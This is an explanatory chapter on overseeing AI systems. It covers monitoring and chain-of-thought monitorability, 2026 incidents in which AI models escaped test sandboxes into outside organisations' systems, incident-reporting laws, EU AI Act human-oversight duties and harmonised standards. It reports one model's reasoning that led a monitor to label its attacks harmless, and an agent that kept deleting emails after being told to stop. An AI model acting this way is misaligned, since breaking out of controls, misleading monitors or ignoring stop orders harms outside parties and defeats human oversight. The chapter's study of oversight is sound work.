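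All of these reviews can happen after the harm. A monitor that blocks actions before they take effect prevents the harm, but at the same error rate it would also block about 10,000 legitimate actions a day.

Reviewing real conversations also intrudes on users' privacy. In 2024, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying how people use AI models without staff reading individual chats. A model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and staff see descriptions of the groups. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, which is easier to recognise across many conversations than in one. To protect privacy, Clio discards groups with too few users, so the results could omit a handful of people seeking help with a weapon.

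### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had entered the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates of the first discoveries, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also from Anthropic, adds a fourth case. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* covers the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted Anthropic's search.

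| When it came to light | What | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | An intruder had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and stopped it |
| July 21 | The intruder was a group of OpenAI models | OpenAI, days after Hugging Face had stopped them |
| July 24 | Claude models had entered three organisations' systems, the earliest in April | Anthropic, on the second day of its review |
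| August | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had done the same in January | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR |

Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything. Anthropic had the transcripts all along, but after the tests it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of them, so it took about seven months to find the January incident.

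Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in the second. People spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 750,000 hours. The larger search found the same four incidents and nothing of similar severity, which is reassuring to the extent that Claude's reviews are reliable.

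Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The classifiers that screen the released Claude Fable 5 for hacking flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and one flag is enough to end a session. Anthropic does not use these classifiers in cybersecurity tests because they flag too much of the intended work. Its new blocking monitors also caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after finding these incidents, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle other kinds of failure.

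Two other monitors did less well. One checks each action in the programming tool Claude Code before it takes effect, and the other reviews transcripts afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions the Claude Code monitor would have blocked | Result of the later review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions; would probably have missed the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
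| Internal research model | 7% | Would have caught the incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor reviewing its actions to classify them as harmless. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record shown to the monitor, the share of actions flagged rose to about 50%.

In July, Anthropic also relied on what the models wrote when it said that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that its own July claims had been too strong.

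### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Many frontier models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads this reasoning may detect a harmful plan before the model carries it out. OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the Hugging Face attack if the monitor had been running.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for this to work:

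1. The model reasons in text and needs to do so for complex tasks.
2. People can read the text.
3. The text reflects the computation that the model actually performs.
4. The monitor recognises harmful behaviour in it.
5. The monitor does better with the reasoning than with the actions alone.

The fifth condition failed for Mythos 5, where the monitor did much better without the reasoning. It held for the internal research model, which the monitor would probably have missed without the reasoning. A company could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without, and investigate if either raised an alarm, but it would have more false alarms to review.

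Researchers expect this kind of monitoring to weaken for several reasons. Models may become faster and more capable if developers let them reason in internal numbers instead of words. Penalising a model for writing down bad intentions can teach it to hide them. Anthropic tries not to train on the reasoning, but found that a fraction of its training runs had done so by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that the same model produces both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding the answer may change the reasoning too.

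Some models have already become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

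Making sure that models still need to reason in text may not be enough to keep monitoring reliable. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found failures in models that did need to, though the largest model tested had 31 billion parameters. More encouragingly, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training models specifically to be monitorable improved monitoring, including for models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors. Nobody yet knows how well this improvement survives further training or deliberate evasion.

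Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a measurement for each condition and to give qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have together reported all five indicators, but no single company has reported all of them. Publishing the measurements would let governments follow the decline but might not stop it, since OpenAI disclosed Astra's results and still released the model. A safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning therefore needs new evidence for every model.

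### What companies must report

California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident". *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines this as any of the following:

- someone gains access to the weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
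- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this definition, and Illinois's law closely follows those of the other two states, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the EU, a voluntary code of practice explains how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their reporting duty. METR (2026) compares the rules.

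| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, in force from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from establishing it or having reason to believe it | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, in force from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
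| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised totals once a year.

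None of these rules covers the CV screener. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, its provider must report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against older applicants could qualify.

SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack, that summer's best-known incident. A California official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", and Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the Anthropic incidents either. KQED attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety tests, but in the law's text that exclusion applies only to the trigger for deception of the developer. The other triggers depend on physical injury or catastrophic harm, and these incidents show no sign of either. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois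 would have made no difference, because the triggers there are almost the same. The EU code might cover such a case, depending on whether the AI Office considers the breach serious.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A duty to report any unauthorised entry into an outside system would have covered all four Anthropic incidents. It would also produce reports of many minor cases, which the agency would need staff to sort.

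California accepts reports from the public through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Hugging Face could have used it, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July did not know anyone had broken in.

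## The person who must oversee the system

A monitor's alarm helps only if someone reads it, judges whether it is real and acts on it, and people make mistakes at each step. Recruiters who check scores and engineers who approve an agent's commands make mistakes too. How many mistakes people make depends partly on what the software gives them to work with, which the EU AI Act regulates for high-risk systems.

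### The five abilities in Article 14

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. The overseer must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The Article mostly doesn't specify the technical means, so the second and third columns below give possible ways to meet each requirement.

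| The overseer must be able to | The software could supply | In the CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and spot anomalies | Test results, live measurements and an estimate of each output's uncertainty | "64, plausibly 55 to 73" instead of "64" |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Time to think, and a chance to form a view first | The recruiter rates the CV before the score appears |
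| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation and the evidence behind it | The passages that lowered the score |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system at all | An override that is as easy as agreeing | The recruiter invites a rejected applicant, and no later filter removes the applicant again |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop mechanism that the model cannot block | Scoring stops, applications wait for a recruiter, and no automatic rejections go out |

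With a threshold of 70, a score of "64" looks like a clear rejection, while a range of "55 to 73" gives the recruiter a reason to read the CV. The screener could produce such a range by scoring several reworded versions of the same CV. The range shows how much the wording affects the score, but it may not reveal bias, because a biased system can give every version the same low score.

The requirement about automation bias is unusual because it concerns the overseer's state of mind. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty falls on the provider, although the context of use also causes the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides whether a recruiter has ten minutes or thirty seconds for each CV. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the requirement to be hard to enforce.

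### Meaningful human control

A recruiter could formally have all five abilities and still have little real control. Philosophers have tried to say what is missing, mostly in debates about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that having a person present is not enough, because that person may lack information or press a button by reflex. The paper adapts a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. It derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control from this theory.

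**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Its behaviour would have to change in the right way if the reasons or facts were different. One classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which was in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

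**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects.

The CV screener probably fails the first condition. The employer's relevant reasons are that an applicant can do the job and that the law forbids discrimination. Suppose two applicants have the same skills and experience, but one graduated in 1990 and gets a lower score because the employers in the training data rarely hired such people. The graduation date then plays the same part as the snow. The employer may be able to fix this without changing the model, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow designers to change a system's surroundings, for example by adding a separate lane for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. The employer could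 use the screener only for jobs where tests have found no such difference in scores.

The second condition can fail even when everyone means well. The provider's engineers may know that older women get low scores but assume that recruiters will correct for it. The recruiters may accept that they would be blamed for a discriminatory rejection but believe that the scores are fair. Then nobody both understands the system and feels responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between the programmers of a weapon and the commander who uses it.

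Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. An employer that bought the screener to keep out older applicants, and knew exactly how it worked, would have meaningful control of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and they also accept that people will disagree about whose reasons are relevant. Their account is more useful for finding gaps in responsibility than for predicting whether a busy recruiter will notice a wrong score, which requires experiments.

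### How people and AI perform together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments. They compared performance using Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with the better of the two, the combination gained when people outperformed the AI and lost when the AI outperformed people.

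Most of those systems predated generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them included in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone. The results varied greatly between experiments. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers.

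Both analyses concern average performance at a task, but most overseers have a narrower job. An overseer who slightly lowers average performance may still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster. The analyses still undermine the assumption that adding a person to a good system can only help.

### Professionals with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that is much closer to the CV screener. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had done a task beforehand, which in the hiring version was adding up numbers. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who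 had done well.

A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had and warned the last group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, because the professionals were equally likely to follow either system. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians.

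The professionals often rejected the systems' advice. Even when a system graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. They overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences. In interviews, 13 participants generally put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

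Participants in a University of Washington experiment deferred to AI far more. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that they chose three of five candidates to interview, of whom four were qualified and had equal credentials. They had no AI advice in the first round, then received simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. They followed biased recommendations about 90% of the time, according to Norton (2026) in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

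The difference may come from the experiments' designs. Participants have little reason to disagree with the advice when candidates are equally qualified, while the professionals in Italy and Germany saw applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score. Neither experiment involved real hiring, but in both, people's choices shifted toward those of a biased system, and having a person make the final decision did not remove the bias.

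### Whether explanations improve judgement

Explanations are the most common remedy for poor oversight, and they seem to increase people's trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. But an overseer needs to trust the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

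*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that measured the effect of explanations separately for correct and wrong AI advice. When the advice was correct, explanations raised the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, 40.0% of people corrected it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference small enough to be chance. The explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI, but there was no sign that they helped people recognise its mistakes.

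This may also explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over unaided people in experiments where the AI gave explanations. If the AI is usually right, people who agree with it more often will score better, even if they catch no more of its errors.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that people treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and do not evaluate its content. It cites a neuroradiology study in which fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations. It suggests making the user do some checking, for example by asking why the recommendation might be wrong.

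Showing the underlying evidence may work better. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who used the AI's explanations tended to trust it more, while those who used the evidence behind its verdict tended to trust it less. People may have used the evidence because they already distrusted the AI, since one participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Even so, a recruiter can check a score more easily against the passages that lowered it than against a paragraph about the applicant's "limited fit".

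### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to finish a task, and its overseer cannot study them all. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that software developers oversee agents in four ways: they set limits in advance, plan the work together with the agent, watch it as it runs, and review the result.

The most familiar control is the approval prompt, which pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But in a test the company paid for, one prompt per session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the 1,053 professional testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate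 fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automated check, which uses an AI model to block risky actions, stopped 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that it allowed. Adding the testers' judgement to the check would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so developers at work may be more careful, but the difference would have to be very large to reverse the result.

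Human approval worked much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked slightly more of the seven, on average, than an automated check did. But they made only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to daily use.

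The third group in Yan's experiment set standing rules. For each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". This group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Standing rules save effort and add protection only if people are willing to choose "never".

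Many approval prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Approving a routine-looking command to run a set-up script, for instance, authorises whatever the script contains.

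People look harder at a plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, perhaps because a plan is in ordinary language and comes before any work is done. A sandbox, a sealed environment that keeps an agent's mistakes from affecting anything outside it, also reduces the number of decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer permission prompts, but adds that a sandbox only works if someone configures it correctly. The employer could let the letter-sending agent read one folder and write drafts without approval, and require approval only before it sends a letter.

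Experienced users are less likely to approve each step. The Decoder describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. This could be a sensible switch from approving every action to watching for problems, provided users can recognise them.

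In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice an agent's mistakes by giving 36 participants programming tasks in which its code was correct, failed visibly, or contained a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem or misread evidence of it. Logged activity, such as clicks and test runs, is therefore a poor sign of effective oversight, because it does not show that anyone examined the right thing.

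### Stopping and undoing

Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to. Both instructions were only text for the model to interpret. A working stop mechanism sits in the ordinary software around the model, where it can cut off the agent's access to email and files regardless of what the model writes next.

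Stopping an agent can also leave a task half finished. If the employer halts the agent after 20 of 40 letters, the software needs to record which letters went out and keep the rest in a queue, so that nobody gets two letters or none. Keeping earlier versions of files makes deletions reversible. Letters are harder to take back, but the employer could hold each one for an hour before sending it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats effects that remain after a system is restored as a separate kind of harm to measure.

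Claude Code's automated check hands control back to the user for manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This is a problem because the user must then judge a session that has already looked risky, and manual approval did worse than the automated check in Anthropic's own test. For the most serious actions, such as sending secret data outside the company, the check always refuses, and users who want the action must leave the automated mode or run the command themselves.

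### Oversight that protects the system from criticism

Poor oversight may be worse than useless if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. As a result, he argued, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms by giving a false sense of security, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm the algorithms cause.

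In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a secret risk score in sentencing, partly because they remained free to disagree with it. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false match by facial recognition software, and blame fell on the officers who had relied on it. If the screener rejects older women, the employer's provider could defend itself in the same way, by pointing out that a recruiter made every final decision.

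Several replies to Green accept the evidence but hold that better-designed oversight would work.

Choosing well which cases people review is the most promising of these. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. Presumably the second system's errors were easier to pick out in advance. But this approach fails when a system is confidently wrong, as the screener may be about older applicants.

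The evidence for training is weaker. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by only 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. Green doubts that training can overcome automation bias. Teaching recruiters what the screener gets wrong is probably more useful than telling them to be vigilant, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for this kind of guidance.

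A second reviewer helps if the two work independently. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before a deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. If each reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²). Reviewers who see the same uninformative prompt will tend to miss the same commands, so the real figure would be lower.

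Green proposes moving the burden from individuals to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could adopt the system. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly call for integrated oversight systems that regularly monitor outcomes and overrides. A private employer has no electorate, but it could still be required to test its oversight before relying on it. Requiring evidence that oversight works answers Green's objection better than the other replies do, because it would expose an overseer who adds nothing.

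### When a person adds protection

Let *a* be the share of cases that the system gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides. If all mistakes are equally costly, the overseer improves the results when

(1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who were given no explanations corrected 40% of the system's errors and departed from about 30% of its correct advice. At those rates, their decisions would be more accurate than the system's advice only if the system was right less than 57% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, they would correct two errors in every 100 cases and introduce about 29. People would probably defer more to a system they knew to be that accurate, which would lower both rates.

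However, mistakes are rarely equally harmful. In the 95% example, oversight would still reduce total harm if each corrected error were more than about 14 times as harmful as each new one. That ratio is unlikely when a recruiter moves one applicant up and another down, but quite plausible for an agent, where wrongly refusing a command wastes a minute and wrongly approving one can destroy a database. For agents, the main problem is therefore a low *c*.

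A person is most likely to add protection under these conditions:

- The overseer knows something that the system does not, or can find it out, for example by phoning an applicant about a gap in a CV.
- The fault is visible when the overseer decides. A prompt that lists the 300 files a command will delete is better than one that shows the command.
- There are few enough decisions to allow for thought, and faults turn up often enough to keep people looking for them.
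- The overseer has clear guidance on when to override, and disagreeing with the system does not harm their career.
- The intervention takes effect before the harm does, or someone can reverse the harm.

An employer can test whether its recruiters meet these conditions by planting CVs with known scoring errors among the real ones, then counting how many of the errors the recruiters correct and how many accurate scores they overturn. It can repeat the test after they have used the system for a year.

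## Technical standards that turn legal duties into checks

An employer can plant wrong scores among its CVs and count how many its recruiters correct, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how many they should correct. Most of the Act's other duties for high-risk systems are just as general. Technical standards are supposed to turn these duties into requirements that a company can follow and an assessor can check.

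### The AI Act's structure and timetable

The Act came into force in August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few practices, puts strict duties on high-risk systems, requires some others to be identified as AI, and sets no specific requirements for most. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring.

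The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its researchers last updated in October 2026, gives the main dates.

| Date | Rules that take effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, at first without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III, including the CV screener |
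| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The last two dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties on hiring software would have begun, and postponed them by 16 months. Its preamble lists late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons why the compliance burden was "heavier than expected". Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that without standards, every provider has to invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors have little basis for comparing these proofs.

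A provider that sells a high-risk system before the duties begin can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, until it significantly changes the design. This could apply to version 4.2 of the CV screener, on sale since March 2026. The exemption gives providers a reason to put off redesigning a product, even to fix a fault.

### From Article 17 to a cited standard

Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. This means written policies and procedures on 13 subjects, including testing, data management, incident reporting and who in the company is responsible for what. It is the first part of the Act to get a harmonised standard, EN 18286, which went through these steps:

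1. In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, for standards on high-risk AI. The request covered ten subjects, including quality management. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025.
2. Their joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, wrote the draft. National standards bodies appoint its experts. In the text, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and an annex matches the requirements to the provisions of the Act that they cover.
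3. A public enquiry on the draft began in late 2025. At this stage, anyone can comment through a national standards body. Normally, the national bodies then hold a formal vote.
4. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.
5. The Commission assessed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, with effect from 14 October.

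Since then, a provider that follows EN 18286 has had a presumption of conformity with the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. A provider that uses another method has to show that the method is good enough. The presumption shifts the burden of proof, but the duty remains, and an authority can still show that the provider broke the law.

The European Commission described how it reviews standards in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. Seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission's checklist covers whether a requirement leaves room for arbitrary choices, whether independent testers could reproduce the tests, and whether requirements apply to the product instead of the company's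 competence or resources. That last criterion doesn't suit EN 18286 well, because the standard supports Article 17, which is about how the company works.

### What EN 18286 requires and what it leaves unmeasured

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle, for providers in any sector. Its claim that "this standard changes everything" seems too strong, because the standard covers only one article of the EU AI Act.

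The standard requires the CV-screening provider to have a procedure that sets out which tests it runs before, during and after development, and how often. An assessor can check this by asking for the procedure, the test report for version 4.2 and the name of the manager who approved the release. If the report doesn't exist, the provider has failed to follow its own system.

But a provider can follow all its procedures and still sell a discriminatory product. The test reported on the invented model card found a gap of seven percentage points between younger and older applicants, which fails the American four-fifths rule. The provider could run that test on schedule, file the result, have the right manager sign it and release the product. Its quality management system would be in order, but the provider might still be breaching discrimination law or the Act's articles on risk and data.

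### The standards still in draft

In late October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the other standards under development.

| Subject | Draft | Progress | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Went to enquiry in May 2026 | How to find, estimate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
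| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, now in three parts | Went to enquiry in May 2026 as one document | The Act's duties on each of the three subjects |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Went to enquiry in May 2026 | Attacks on AI systems and how to judge the defences |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281 | In development | Evaluation of computer vision, so of no use for software that reads CVs |
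| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development | Concepts, measures and requirements |

The German standards body, DIN (2026), took comments on the cybersecurity draft until 15 July. According to DIN's project page, the draft sets out objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal.

CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the most important standards ready by the end of 2026. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to citation. If the others take as long, providers of hiring software will have about eight months to apply them before December 2027. Another delay like the earlier ones would again leave providers without standards when the duties begin.

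The most important draft for the CV screener is probably CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm and requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

Suppose two providers sell identical screening tools, and both find the seven-point gap between older and younger applicants. One decided in advance to accept a gap of up to five points, and the other up to ten. Both followed the same process, but the first has to correct its product while the second can sell it. The second provider would have to justify its ten-point limit, and the draft has annexes on evidence for such criteria and on interference with fundamental rights, but those annexes are only guidance.

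### Standards for processes and standards for results

Many product standards set a limit on a test result. To test a cycle helmet under the European standard EN 1078, a laboratory puts a metal head inside the helmet and drops them together so that they hit an anvil at about 5.4 metres per second. The helmet fails if the head's deceleration exceeds 250 times the acceleration of gravity, however well the factory keeps its records.

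A limit like this is much harder to write for AI. A standard that required an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for hiring software would have to specify whose applications to test, because a screener may treat nurses and accountants differently. It would also have to specify the cut-off, because the ratio may differ between the top fifth of applicants and the top twentieth. And it would need a rule for uncertainty, because even the earlier audit of 600 applicants could not distinguish a fair screener from a biased one.

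Bisconti and Galisai give further reasons. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a standard has to define how much variation is acceptable. Providers update models often, so a result from launch may not hold a month later. AI is also usually one part of a larger system, and the harm depends on what people do with its output. Above all, the tolerable error rate depends on the use. A miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be too high for medical diagnosis, so no single number can suit every high-risk system.

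*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reaches a similar conclusion about accuracy. Standards may not be able to prescribe measures and thresholds for every system, but they can require providers to show that the ones they chose are appropriate. Such a process standard is useful because a provider that has to write down a threshold such as "ten points", and its reasons for choosing it, gives a regulator a specific decision to challenge.

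Bisconti and Galisai want two layers of standards. General standards would define methods and evidence, and sector standards would set numerical thresholds, such as the minimum share of sick patients that a diagnostic tool must detect. Hiring seems a good candidate for a sector standard, since the four-fifths rule shows that an authority can settle on a number. But the European Union's 2026 amendment calls for further standards only where AI is part of a product covered by EU safety law, which excludes hiring software.

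### Assessment by the provider itself

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider needs a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider carries out this assessment itself:

1. It checks its quality management system against Article 17.
2. It examines its technical file to see whether the product meets the requirements on risk, data, logging, oversight, accuracy and so on.
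3. It checks that the development process and the plan for monitoring after sale match the file.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

The CV screener does not need an outside assessment before it goes on sale. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products. AI in a regulated product follows that product's assessment procedure, which may also involve a notified body.

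The missing thresholds are more serious because the CV-screening provider decides how large a gap is acceptable, measures it, and judges whether its own decision and measurement comply with the law.

### ISO, NIST and the code of practice

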